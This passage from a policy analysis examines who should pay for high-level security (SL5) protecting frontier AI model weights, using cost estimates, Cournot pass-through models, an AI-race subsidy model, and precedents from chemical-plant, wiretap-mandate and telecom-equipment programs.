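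In the comparison below, both companies pay the same amount for buildings, staff and research. Only the computing overhead changes with company size.

| | Anthropic at its third-quarter 2026 rate | Smaller developer with Anthropic's 2025 finances |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $67.8bn | $4.6bn |
| Annual computing expense | $39.5bn | $5.8bn |
| Low estimate | $1.1bn | $0.8bn |
| As a share of revenue | 1.6% | 17% |
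| As a share of computing expense | 2.8% | 13% |
| High estimate | $16.4bn | $13.1bn |
| As a share of revenue | 24% | 285% |
| As a share of computing expense | 42% | 224% |

The smaller company could perhaps afford the low estimate with help from investors. Anthropic raised $13 billion in one funding round in September 2025, but spending at the high estimate would have used up all of that in a year. A new company would struggle to pay either estimate. When Anthropic was founded in 2021, its first large funding round raised $124 million, less than a fifth of the $700 million that buildings, staff and research would cost each year in the low estimate.

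These figures probably overstate the burden on small companies. A small developer could rent space in a secure data center and pay only for what it used. It might not need SL5, because the draft standard applies only to models above a capability threshold that the developer sets. A legal mandate could set a similar threshold. But a small company that trained a model above the threshold would face a much heavier burden than Anthropic and have less influence over chipmakers. A strict mandate without shared facilities or financial help could therefore protect the largest developers from new competitors.

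### Money, willingness and time

Leading developers could start on SL5 with the money they have, but their willingness is more doubtful. When Nevo wrote the sprint proposal, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could give substantial help to someone trying to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both may have strengthened their plans since then. Fear of falling behind rivals also gives developers a reason to wait.

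Time is the hardest constraint. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's proposal, envisions a two-to-three-year program. Powerful AI may arrive before such a program ends, and before the SL5 task force's target of 2028 or 2029. Rijo quotes Anthropic's amended prospectus, in which the company warns that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Anthropic also told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

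The SL5 Task Force's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. The group wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, which would require having the right buildings, chips and vetted staff ready beforehand. In 2025 Thiergart thought the effort was already about three years late.

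Developers are also now signing contracts that will determine where their models run for many years. Anthropic's commitments extend to 2045, and at least $121.3 billion of them are for Google's cloud. If these contracts don't require secure buildings and chips, Anthropic may later have to pay to rebuild the facilities or move its most sensitive work elsewhere. Adding the requirements before construction starts would also cost money, but it would avoid some of the delay from rebuilding or moving. A subsidy paid after the buildings are finished would be much less useful.

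For a leading developer, delay is a bigger obstacle than cost, and unwillingness to fall behind rivals makes the delay worse. For a smaller company, the cost alone could be prohibitive. A mandate would best address the leading developers' problem if it applied to all of them at once and set early deadlines for building plans and chip orders. Whether they would also need public money depends partly on how much of the cost their customers would pay.

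## How much of a security cost competing developers can pass on

Frontier developers could probably pass on to customers most of a security cost that rose with their sales and affected all of them at once. They would pass on much less of a fixed cost, or of a cost that affected only one developer. Most of the cost of strong security is fixed, so investors would probably pay for most of it in the first few years.

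### A cost that hits one company or all of them

Economists often study pass-through with a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Several companies sell the same product, each chooses how much to sell, and the price settles where customers buy the total. Suppose that *n* companies together sell *Q* units at a price of *P* = *a* − *Q*, so the price falls steadily as sales grow. A company with a cost of *c* per unit earns the most when it sells *P* − *c* units. Adding up the sales of all the companies and solving for the price gives:

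*P* = (*a* + the sum of the companies' unit costs) ÷ (*n* + 1)

If a rule adds $1 to the unit cost of each of *n* companies, the sum of their unit costs grows by *n* dollars and the price rises by *n*/(*n* + 1) of a dollar. If the extra cost hits only one company, the price rises by 1/(*n* + 1) of a dollar. With four companies, pass-through is 80 percent when the cost hits all of them and 20 percent when it hits only one.

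The table applies the formula to four identical AI developers. It uses invented numbers, with *a* set at $25 and each developer's unit cost at $5. Sales are in billions of units.

| | Before the rule | $1 cost hits all four | $1 cost hits one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $9.00 | $9.80 | $9.20 |
| Sales of a developer that pays the cost | 4.0bn (before paying) | 3.8bn | 3.2bn |
| Its profit | $16.0bn | $14.4bn | $10.2bn |
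| Profit of a rival that doesn't pay | | | $17.6bn |

When all four developers pay, each spends $3.8 billion on security and loses about $1.6 billion of profit. A developer that acts alone spends $3.2 billion but loses about $5.8 billion of profit, because it also loses a fifth of its sales while its rivals grow. A mandate that covers all four removes most of that loss without public money.

According to the second premise of the funding argument, developers can't recover their costs because they compete with each other. In this model, however, companies pass on more of a shared cost when there is more competition, and ten companies would pass on 91 percent. Companies in a very competitive market have thin profit margins, so they can't absorb much of the cost. The economics consultancy Oxera notes that theory predicts full pass-through when a market resembles perfect competition, and that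 a British inquiry into petrol retailing found rates close to 100 percent.

An unregulated monopolist, by contrast, passes on only half. With the numbers above, it would charge $15 before the rule and $15.50 afterwards. It was already charging the most profitable price, and raising it by more than 50 cents would lose too many sales. A utility can recover nearly all of its security costs because a regulator holds its price below the monopoly level and lets the price rise when costs do. In theory, this kind of regulation leads to pass-through close to 100 percent, according to Oxera's *Pass-on in regulated industries* (2018), though in practice it is more complicated.

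The percentages depend on how customers respond to higher prices. If a 1 percent price increase always reduced the industry's sales by 2 percent, four companies would pass on about 114 percent of a shared cost. The 80 percent figure is therefore a rough guide and not an estimate for AI.

A preference for round subscription prices, such as $20 a month rather than $20.80, makes less difference to pass-through than it might seem. *Focal pricing constraints and pass through of input cost changes* (2026), an economics working paper, proves that in a simple model such price points leave the expected pass-through unchanged. Suppose a developer charges $20 and changes its price only in steps of $5. An extra cost that would justify an 80-cent increase usually has no effect, but about 16 percent of the time it leads the developer to charge $25, so the average increase is still 80 cents.

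### Rivals outside the mandate

Developers can pass on less if some of their competitors don't have to follow the rule. When a cost hits some companies but not others, those that pay it may absorb part or all of it to stay competitive, as Oxera's *Pass-on at the interface of economics and law* (2019) explains. In the Cournot model, a mandate that covers *m* of *n* equal companies raises the price by *m*/(*n* + 1) of the cost:

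| Developers under the mandate | Equal rivals outside it | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 80% |
| 4 | 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 57% |
| 4 | 4 | 44% |

Chinese developers are the obvious rivals outside a US mandate. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could give them an advantage if China doesn't impose similar ones. The US could apply its rule to foreign companies that sell to Americans, but this would not help much against open-weight models. Once a developer publishes its weights, it no longer needs to protect them from theft, so the rule would add nothing to its costs from then on.

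Open-weight models can also limit prices more tightly than the table suggests. Any cloud company can run one, so competition pushes its price toward the cost of computing power. Suppose an open model costs $6 per unit and a customer thinks a leading private model is worth $3 more. The customer will switch to the open model if the private one costs more than $9, however much its developer spends on security. Customers who need the best model will pay more than that. Nobody knows yet how many customers of each kind there will be, and *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes significant uncertainty about how much of the market "good enough" models will capture.

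Some customers might pay extra for security. According to CNAS, businesses and governments tend to be more cautious than consumers, who often can't judge how safe a product is. A bank may well pay more to a developer that protects the bank's data, but it has less reason to pay for protecting the model's weights, because most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

### Who pays a fixed cost

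The formulas above apply to costs that grow with each sale. A shielded building costs the same whether the developer has a million customers or ten million, so its cost doesn't change how much the company earns from one more sale or which price is most profitable.

European courts must decide a similar question in cartel cases: how much of an illegal overcharge a company passed on to its own customers. Under the European Commission's guidelines for these cases, fixed costs typically don't affect prices, "at least not in the short run," as the law firm Simmons & Simmons puts it in *European Commission adopts Passing-on Guidelines*. Another law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Continues Promotion of Cartel Damages Claims in Pass-On Guidelines*, adds that pass-through is also low when a cost is a small part of a company's variable costs and its prices are hard to adjust.

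In the earlier estimates of what SL5 would cost a leading developer, only the computing overhead could grow with sales. It makes up $0.4 billion of the low estimate of $1.1 billion a year, and $3.9 billion of the high estimate of $16.4 billion. If all developers passed on 80 percent of this overhead and none of the other costs, a developer would at first recover about 29 percent of the low estimate and 19 percent of the high one. A developer that acted alone and passed on 20 percent of the overhead would recover about 7 percent of the low estimate and 5 percent of the high one. These percentages are too high, because some of the overhead would fall on research and training.

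Investors pay whatever the developer can't recover. They already cover losses at developers that charge less than their full costs, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. A company that sets a low price to win customers is unlikely to raise it to cover the cost of a new secure building. During a chip shortage, however, security overhead could raise prices even if no company tried to pass on the cost, because it would leave less computing power to sell.

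In the long run, fixed costs can raise customers' prices by reducing the number of companies. In the four-developer example, each company earns $16 billion before fixed costs. Suppose research and training cost each $12 billion, leaving $4 billion. With five companies, each would earn only $11.1 billion before fixed costs, so a fifth would stay out.

If a mandate then adds $3 billion to each company's fixed costs, all four companies survive, the price stays at $9, and each company's investors lose the $3 billion. If it adds $5 billion, each company's fixed costs rise to $17 billion, but it earns only $16 billion before fixed costs. One company leaves the market, and the other three raise the price to $10. Each then earns $25 billion before fixed costs and $8 billion after, twice its profit before the mandate. Customers pay the higher price, and investors in the company that left lose their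 money.

An expensive mandate can therefore benefit the developers that survive it. A leading company might welcome a mandate that its smaller rivals can't afford, which complicates the claim that developers resist mandates. Such a company's public support for security doesn't prove that the mandate would be cheap or fair.

### Why a developer may underspend on security it can afford

Suppose a security program costing $1 billion a year would lower the yearly chance that someone steals a developer's best model from 10 percent to 5 percent. A theft would cost the developer $10 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $50 billion. On average, the program would save the developer $0.5 billion a year and everyone else $2.5 billion. The total savings would be three times the program's cost, but the developer would lose $0.5 billion a year on it, however much cash it had.

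Mitch and colleagues found this reasoning behind security rules for chemical plants and nuclear reactors, where a failure could hurt the public more than the company. In the example, a subsidy for half the cost would let the developer break even. A mandate with an expected penalty of $500 million a year for noncompliance would do the same at no cost to taxpayers.

Critics of regulation reply that developers already have strong reasons to protect their models, including their reputation with the businesses that trust them with data. If a theft cost the developer $30 billion instead of $10 billion, the program would save the developer $1.5 billion a year, and the developer would buy it without government involvement.

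The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a developer would lose from a theft, which depends on who steals the model. A commercial rival might take the developer's customers, but a foreign intelligence agency that used the model for hacking might take none, and the developer might never find out. Developers therefore probably have a much stronger private incentive to protect against competitors and criminals than against states. This would fit the report that most developers had reached only SL2 or SL3, although they may also have stopped there because the higher levels are difficult to reach.

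Developers' public commitments are also weaker evidence than they look. Mitch and colleagues point out that the published security plans use different tests, thresholds and protections, and that nothing guarantees a company will follow its plan when the plan conflicts with its commercial interests. Former employees of leading developers have said their companies were lax about safety and security because they did not want to slow down.

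Companies' fear of falling behind rivals is a separate problem from harm to outsiders. According to Mitch and colleagues, common requirements can reduce this fear if each company trusts that the others face the same standard. Inspection therefore matters to the companies that comply as well as to the public.

### A model of subsidies in an AI race

A subsidy can make a race more dangerous if companies spend it on going faster. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied this with a mathematical model of companies competing to build a powerful AI system. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its results are:

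Performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)^*β*

Safety = *A* × (computing power for safety)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, while *α* and *β* measure how quickly the results improve with more computing power. The most important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder safety becomes as the system gets more capable. Safety here means the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80 percent chance of avoiding one.

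A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize if no disaster happens, and a disaster hurts everyone. Each developer chooses the spending that is best for itself given what the others do.

Cheaper computing power can make a disaster more or less likely. If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its safety score is multiplied by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19 percent. If *θ* is 1.5, they get 16 percent worse, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Jensen and colleagues found that for identical developers, a higher price for computing power makes a disaster less likely exactly when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, so in that case a general subsidy for computing power would make a disaster more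 likely.

A subsidy for a single developer can work if it is enormous, because the other developers then have almost no chance of winning and the favored one can spend heavily on safety without worrying about them. A smaller subsidy can make things worse by intensifying the race. Jensen and colleagues add that even an enormous subsidy might fail if developers value a more capable system for its own sake, not just for beating rivals.

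In the model, the best choice of whom to subsidize depends on *θ*. Jensen and colleagues tested a subsidy that halved the price of computing power in a race where one developer was twice as productive as the other. When *θ* was low and either developer could cause a disaster, subsidizing the leader was worse than subsidizing the other company, because the other company cut corners as it fell further behind. When *θ* was fairly high, subsidizing the leader was best because it relieved the pressure on the company most likely to win. When *θ* was higher still, subsidizing neither was best.

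Helping the more cautious developer is also not always the better choice. It was better if only the winner could cause a disaster and the other developer greatly underestimated how difficult safety was, but this result did not hold when every developer could cause a disaster. If the cautious developer was the one that expected a disaster to harm it more, helping the less cautious developer was often better, because a cautious developer doesn't cut safety much when it falls behind, while a reckless one becomes safer once it has a comfortable lead.

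Theft resembles the case in which every developer can cause a disaster, because a spy can steal from a developer that is behind in the race. This weakens the argument for giving money to whichever developer seems most responsible. For security, *θ* is also plausibly above zero, since better models attract more skilled thieves.

But the model is only a loose guide to security policy. It covers accidents, not theft, and developers in it can't enter or leave the race. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many combinations of assumptions but did not prove them in general. Most importantly, developers in the model can spend the subsidy on performance as well as safety. A grant that pays only for verified security would limit this, though it might still free up some of their own money for performance. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits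 to a level of safety in return for cheaper computing power.

### Chemical plants without cost recovery

Chemical companies followed a federal security mandate for 16 years without any right to charge customers for the cost. The Department of Homeland Security created the mandate, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a facility that uses high-risk chemicals, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit agency.

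The program applied only to facilities that the government considered high-risk, about 7 percent of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities. Like AI developers under a US mandate, some of these high-risk facilities probably competed with companies that didn't have to pay. A facility could also leave the program by removing its dangerous chemicals, keeping less of them or switching to weaker concentrations.

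The mandate cost much less than the government expected. In its *Retrospective Analysis of the 2007 Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the program, compared the 2007 forecast with data from the program's first ten years. The figures below are in 2017 dollars, discounted at 7 percent a year and rounded.

| Ten-year cost to chemical companies | 2007 forecast | Later estimate |
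|---|---|---|
| Fences, cameras and other security measures | $6,126m | $112m |
| Security officers' time | $2,322m | $953m |
| Background checks, training and drills | $977m | $458m |
| Reporting, inspections and other costs | $413m | $160m |
| Total | $9,838m | $1,682m |

The average high-risk facility paid about $487,000 over ten years, compared with a forecast of almost $1.7 million. The original forecast assumed 5,000 high-risk facilities, but there were only 3,216. Many already had fences and alarms, although CISA couldn't tell whether companies had installed them for ordinary business reasons or because they expected the rule. The program set 18 performance standards and let companies choose how to meet them, so they could pick cheaper measures than the government had assumed.

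The later estimate may leave out the cost of cybersecurity measures, even though cybersecurity was one of the 18 standards. The specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2020) reported finding no such cost in CISA's analysis. CISA also calculated what the facilities spent but didn't examine whether they raised their prices, so the study doesn't show how much of the cost reached customers.

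The chemical forecast was too high largely because plants already had much of the equipment. Most of the buildings and chips that SL5 requires don't exist yet, so the chemical case doesn't show that SL5 will also cost a sixth of what people expect.

Nearly half of the first 83 facilities that the government checked against their approved security plans did not fully comply, according to Anderson (2019), in *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)*. Officials chose to work with these companies instead of fining them. By May 2018 inspectors had carried out 3,553 compliance inspections and ordered corrective action at only two facilities. GAO counted penalties totaling less than $39,000 from fiscal year 2015 onward. By June 2023, 3,070 of the 3,242 facilities then in the program had approved plans, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics*.

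The low number of corrective orders could mean that companies complied well or that inspectors were lenient. An agency official later said that about a third of site visits had historically revealed security gaps, according to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*. This suggests that leniency explains at least some of the low number. MeriTalk reported that CISA's director credited the program with improving security at high-risk facilities by 60 percent, but Anderson had noted that the government's method of scoring security improvements didn't measure whether a facility had become less vulnerable to attack. There is good evidence that companies in a competitive industry will write security plans and admit inspectors without cost recovery, but weaker evidence of how much safer they became.

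Other industries also had enforcement problems that paying companies' security costs would not have fixed. Mitch and colleagues report that the federal office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while data breaches rose sharply. In the payment card industry, some tools that scan businesses' defenses missed known weaknesses, so insecure businesses received certificates.

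The chemical program ended on July 28, 2023, because Congress let its legal authority expire. Three days earlier, the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, according to the trade blog 3E. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick renewal in the Senate and predicted that "nobody will notice." The industry wanted the program back, and a spokesman for the American Chemistry Council, a trade group, praised its flexible standards. A 2024 attempt to revive it through the annual defense bill failed despite support from the industry and both parties, according to HSToday.

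The lapse could have been a test of the claim that companies spend too little on security when nobody makes them, because facility owners now decide for themselves how much protection they need. If most had kept their guards and alarms, that would suggest their own incentives were enough. But CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the effects, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could easily review. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

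Every company and trade association that GAO interviewed said their most significant security challenge was losing the program's checks against the government's terrorist watchlist. The program had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. The checks cost CISA only about $500,000 a year, but companies couldn't buy them elsewhere because the private sector has no access to the list. AI developers that want the government to help vet their staff may value a mandate for the same reason.

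The chemical companies' support for their mandate shows that an industry can accept security rules without cost recovery when the rules are flexible and fairly cheap. A mandate at SL5 would be neither, and the low estimate of its cost to one AI developer for one year is about two thirds of what more than 3,200 chemical facilities spent on their program in ten years. The chemical precedent is more relevant to a mandate at SL3, which would require less new construction and let developers use more of the security they already have.

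## Paying for lab security with public money

The federal government could help pay for AI developers' security by cutting their taxes, reimbursing them, buying from them on terms that cover the cost, or supplying the security itself. Supplying it is probably the best use of public money, because companies can't buy much of what the government would provide. With the other methods, the government could pay for security that a rich developer would have bought anyway. A badly written promise of reimbursement can also keep a mandate from taking effect.

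### Tax credits for security research

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began asking Republicans in Congress to put an AI security tax credit into that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Congress passed the package in July without the credit.

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a tax credit worth 25 percent of what a developer invests in AI security research and responsible development. To qualify, the developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public policy on how it handles dangerous capabilities. The credit would expire after ten years.

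The credit is for research, so it would do little to pay for other costs of complying with a mandate, such as guards' wages and shielded buildings. In the earlier estimates for SL5, research made up about $100 million of the low annual total of $1.1 billion. A 25 percent credit on that research would be $25 million, or about 2 percent of the total. The memo also covers eight research areas, including bias, data privacy and collaboration between humans and AI, so a developer could earn the whole credit without making its weights any harder to steal.

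The value of the credit depends on details that the proposal leaves open. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel describes a hypothetical developer called Matrix that spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel takes 25 percent of this, or $10 million, but then treats it as income on which Matrix pays no tax. A true credit would cut Matrix's tax bill by $10 million. Exempting $10 million of income saves only $2.1 million at the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent.

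It is also unclear whether a developer that spends more than it did the previous year would earn the credit on all of its spending or only on the increase. Haykel's example applies the credit to the full amount. The table assumes that Matrix spent $36 million the year before.

| Design of the credit | Value to Matrix |
|---|---|
| 25% of all qualifying spending | $10.0m |
| 25% of the $4m increase | $1.0m |
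| $10m of income exempt from tax | $2.1m |
| 25% of all qualifying spending, but Matrix has no tax to pay for five years | $6.2m |

In the first design, the government pays $10 million for at most $4 million of extra research, and Matrix may have planned the increase anyway. The second design wastes less money but gives Matrix a much weaker reason to increase its research. Under either design, a company that raises its spending to $40 million and keeps it there receives nothing in the second year. It could collect more by delaying projects one year and bunching them in the next. Comparing each year with a fixed earlier period would remove most of that incentive.

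The last row discounts the $10 million at 10 percent a year, because money that arrives later is worth less. A credit only reduces the tax a company owes, so a company with no taxable profit has to save it for later. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or transferable for such companies. With a refundable credit, the Treasury would pay Matrix the $10 million in cash. With a transferable one, Matrix could sell the credit to a profitable company, perhaps for $9 million. Without either feature, a company as profitable as Google could use its credit immediately, while a start-up that struggles to afford security would have to wait.

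*Racing to Safety*, an SMU Law Review article by the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a broader plan that combines a credit for safety research with tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. The plan would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects. The tax scholar Narotzki, who reviewed an earlier draft, describes tax surcharges on companies that deploy systems with preventable risks. This plan puts more pressure on developers than the 25 percent credit does, because a careless company could lose money as well as miss out on a credit.

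The customer incentive could be very expensive. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) gives the example of a 10 percent tax credit for using a certified model. If customers claimed the credit on half of Anthropic's sales, annualized from the third quarter of 2026, it would cost the Treasury about $3.4 billion a year, three times the low estimate of what SL5 would cost the company.

Arbel makes a good case that a tax credit could change how even rich developers spend their money. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave drug companies a tax credit for research on rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money, but the credit led them to spend more of it on this research, and regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases over the following decades. Arbel thinks the problem with AI developers is also how they allocate resources, and points out that OpenAI promised a safety team 20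 percent of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1 to 2 percent.

The comparison with drugs is weaker when it comes to checking results. A regulator either approves a drug or doesn't, but there is no accepted test for whether safety research has worked. A developer could relabel ordinary engineering as safety research. Arbel replies that companies would be irrational to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, but relabeling only requires a company to give a different description of work it already planned to do. A credit for meeting a physical security standard would be easier to police, because an inspector can see whether a shielded room exists.

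Taking tax credits back after a security failure also gives developers a reason not to look for thefts, because they would lose years of tax benefits by reporting one.

Federal departments had doubts about tax incentives long before anyone proposed one for AI. In 2013 the White House asked several of them how to encourage companies to adopt a voluntary cybersecurity framework. The Department of Commerce's *Recommendations to the President on Incentives for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* advised against studying tax incentives further, because it would be hard to make them large enough to persuade companies without costing the government too much. The Department of Homeland Security's analysis, published as CISA's *Cybersecurity Incentives Study* (2024), ranked them below grants, partly because a company has to spend the money first. It cited research in which tax incentives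 for research and development returned between 0.29 and 2 times their cost. But in 2024 a presidential advisory committee recommended tax deductions or grants for good cybersecurity, MeriTalk reported.

Congress could combine a credit with a mandate by making compliance costs eligible for the credit. The credit would then cover part of the cost of security that the law already required, rather than encourage more of it. Congress would have to drop the requirement that a developer spend more than it did the previous year, because a developer's costs fall once it has finished its secure buildings.

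### Refunding the cost of a mandate

Congress has twice promised to reimburse telecommunications companies for work it wanted done for law enforcement or national security. Both programs fell years behind.

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires phone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out court-approved wiretaps. The government would pay to modify equipment installed by January 1, 1995, and companies would generally pay for anything newer. Congress authorized $500 million for fiscal years 1995 to 1998, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorization of appropriations*.

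An authorization only permits later spending, and most of the money came late. *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008), an audit by the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, shows that the fund received about $103 million in fiscal year 1997 and the other $397 million in 2000 and 2001. The office found that as of March 1998, more than three years after the law passed, companies had not modified any equipment under it and the FBI had not paid them anything.

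The FBI eventually spent about $452 million, or 90 percent of the fund, on licenses for wiretap software. Buying them from manufacturers let it negotiate with a few suppliers instead of every phone company, and it got the price down substantially. But the licenses didn't cover the cost of activating the software. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, in *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), reported the FBI's estimate that only 10 to 20 percent of landline switches, the machines that connect calls, had the software running. One phone company asked for $170 million to activate it, when the fund had about $45 million left.

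Lawsuits over the technical standards caused much of the delay. The law also treated the older equipment as compliant until the FBI agreed to pay for changing it, so the FBI couldn't take the companies to court.

The FBI estimated that about 90 percent of the newer switches on mobile networks had the software running, compared with about half of the older ones that qualified for reimbursement. The comparison is rough, because newer equipment was probably easier to update and the auditors couldn't confirm the estimates. But it doesn't support the idea that companies comply sooner when the government offers to pay.

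The FBI also had trouble judging prices. It paid Verizon and BellSouth $4.5 million to activate the software and took their word for it without testing the switches. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General couldn't tell whether the price was reasonable because the FBI had no independent cost data. By 2004, 88 percent of authorized wiretaps were on portable devices, so the landline work had lost much of its value. Congress took back the last $40 million in 2007.

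The second program pays companies to replace equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE because the US government considers the equipment a security risk. Congress created the program in a 2019 law and gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) $1.9 billion for it in late 2020. Network operators then asked for $5.6 billion, according to Next TV's *FCC Is $3 Billion Short on Rip-and-Replace Funds*. The FCC approved $4.98 billion of this but could at first offer only 39.5 cents per approved dollar.

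The shortfall lasted until December 2024, when Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026, after companies bid $3.572 billion in an auction of radio frequencies (FCC 2026). The program cost taxpayers more than the original $1.9 billion, because the government gave up auction money that it could have spent on something else.

Full funding seems to have helped. The number of completed projects rose from 13 in December 2025 to 53 of 126 in June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). A May 2026 deadline probably helped too, though most of the companies that hadn't finished got extensions. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) says that 35 percent of the companies' latest updates mentioned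 trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 percent six months earlier. Others mentioned worker shortages, bad weather or slow permits. AI developers competing for a few specialized chips and builders could have similar problems, and a larger subsidy might only raise the prices they pay.

The FCC has controlled costs better than the FBI did. It publishes a catalog of typical prices, checks invoices against it, and asks whether a cheaper replacement would do the same job. Inspectors visit sites, and a company that breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem has to return all the money. In May 2026 the FCC proposed fining one company $14,000 for turning inspectors away. It counts fewer than 0.1 percent of payments as improper. But this system depends on knowing what ordinary network equipment costs. Nobody has built an SL5 data center, so nobody could write a reliable price catalog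 for one.

With a fixed grant for meeting the standard, the government wouldn't need to check every invoice. CISA's study favors this approach because a company that finds a cheaper method can keep the savings. But companies' costs differ, and the government doesn't know by how much. Suppose three developers would have to spend $0.8 billion, $1.1 billion and $2 billion to meet a voluntary standard. To persuade all three with a uniform grant, the government would have to offer each $2 billion, spending $6 billion on work that costs $3.9 billion. If the standard were mandatory, it could offer each developer $400 million, or nothing, because they would have to comply anyway.

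A binding mandate therefore makes grants cheaper, as long as companies must comply whether or not they are paid. The companies would then bear the risk that Congress provides too little money, as it did at first for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. The FCC gave priority to companies with two million customers or fewer, and a program for AI could likewise reserve its grants for smaller developers. This would protect competition and avoid paying a company like Anthropic for security it can afford.

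### Charging security to federal contracts

Defense contractors can recover part of their security costs through their sales to the government. Many have cost-type contracts, under which the government pays their allowable costs plus a fee. Federal purchasing rules generally allow a cost if it is reasonable, if at least part of it benefits the contract, and if the rules don't specifically exclude it, as they do alcohol. Guards and network monitoring protect the whole company, so the contractor adds their cost to its overhead and charges each contract a share.

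Suppose a contractor spends $100 million a year on security, and cost-type contracts make up 60 percent of its business. It can bill the government about $60 million, subject to an audit, and must recover the rest through the prices of its other products. A utility divides shared security costs between its federal and state rates in much the same way.

A company that sells at a fixed price has no such right. It can include the expected cost of security in its offer, but it can't charge more if that cost rises later, and it may lose the sale to a rival that spends less. AI developers mostly sell the government the same products they sell to businesses, and agencies usually buy such products at fixed prices. A developer is therefore in a position closer to a merchant generator's than to a traditional defense contractor's.

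Even if agencies switched to cost-type contracts, those contracts would cover only a small part of a leading developer's security costs. Nevo reports that the value of AI-related federal contracts had reached $4.6 billion by August 2023. If one developer with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 received that much every year, the contracts would make up about 7 percent of its sales and cover about $75 million of a $1.1 billion security bill. Federal spending on AI has probably grown since 2023, but the government would pay half of a developer's overhead only if it accounted for half of the developer's sales.

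The government could pay a larger share by buying security directly. For example, an intelligence agency could order a model that runs in an SL5 facility and pay the full cost of building it. The developer would gain experience it could use elsewhere. But the contract would protect only the copy inside the facility, and a spy could steal the same weights from the company's ordinary network. To prevent this, the agency would have to require equal protection for every copy, which would make the contract much more expensive.

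The government could also promise to buy a product before it exists. CISA's study describes a $1.5 billion pilot in which sponsors guaranteed a price for a pneumococcal vaccine that met their specifications. The government could similarly promise to rent a set amount of computing power in data centers that pass an SL5 inspection. It would pay nothing if nobody built one. Builders could use the promise to raise money years ahead, which would suit long construction projects better than a refund.

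Procurement can influence only companies that want federal business, which is partly why CISA's study ranked it below grants. Arbel cites a confrontation between Anthropic and the Department of War (the Defense Department) as evidence that federal purchases matter even to market leaders. But the example also suggests that an unrelated dispute could end the contract that pays for a developer's security.

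Charging overhead to contracts also pays for security that a company already had, and it favors companies with cleared staff and accounts that satisfy federal auditors. It would be easy to combine with a mandate, since the cost of obeying the law normally counts as a reasonable contract cost.

### Security that the government supplies

Nevo's proposed national sprint would give developers services and equipment instead of money. It includes practice attacks by intelligence agencies, research on software and chips, and several kinds of help that a company couldn't easily arrange for itself. The NSA would teach AI and cloud companies its techniques for finding flaws in software. The Commerce Department would trace chips and software from manufacture to use to find where a foreign government could tamper with them. CISA and the Defense Department's vetting agency would develop screening for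 staff with sensitive access.

Intelligence agencies would also collect information about foreign plans to steal or sabotage AI systems, and speed up clearances so that company employees could read the warnings. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also includes sharing threat intelligence with AI labs, as well as developing a tamper-proof enclave for model weights.

The sprint would build secure data centers in stages. The government would first study whether it could convert existing sites. It would then build small pilot facilities that could run AI models but not train them. These could also house a model in an emergency if it proved dangerous after training. The government would build full-scale facilities only after the pilots, and would own and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. Building in stages is the plan's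 best protection against waste, because officials could stop before spending most of the "tens of billions."

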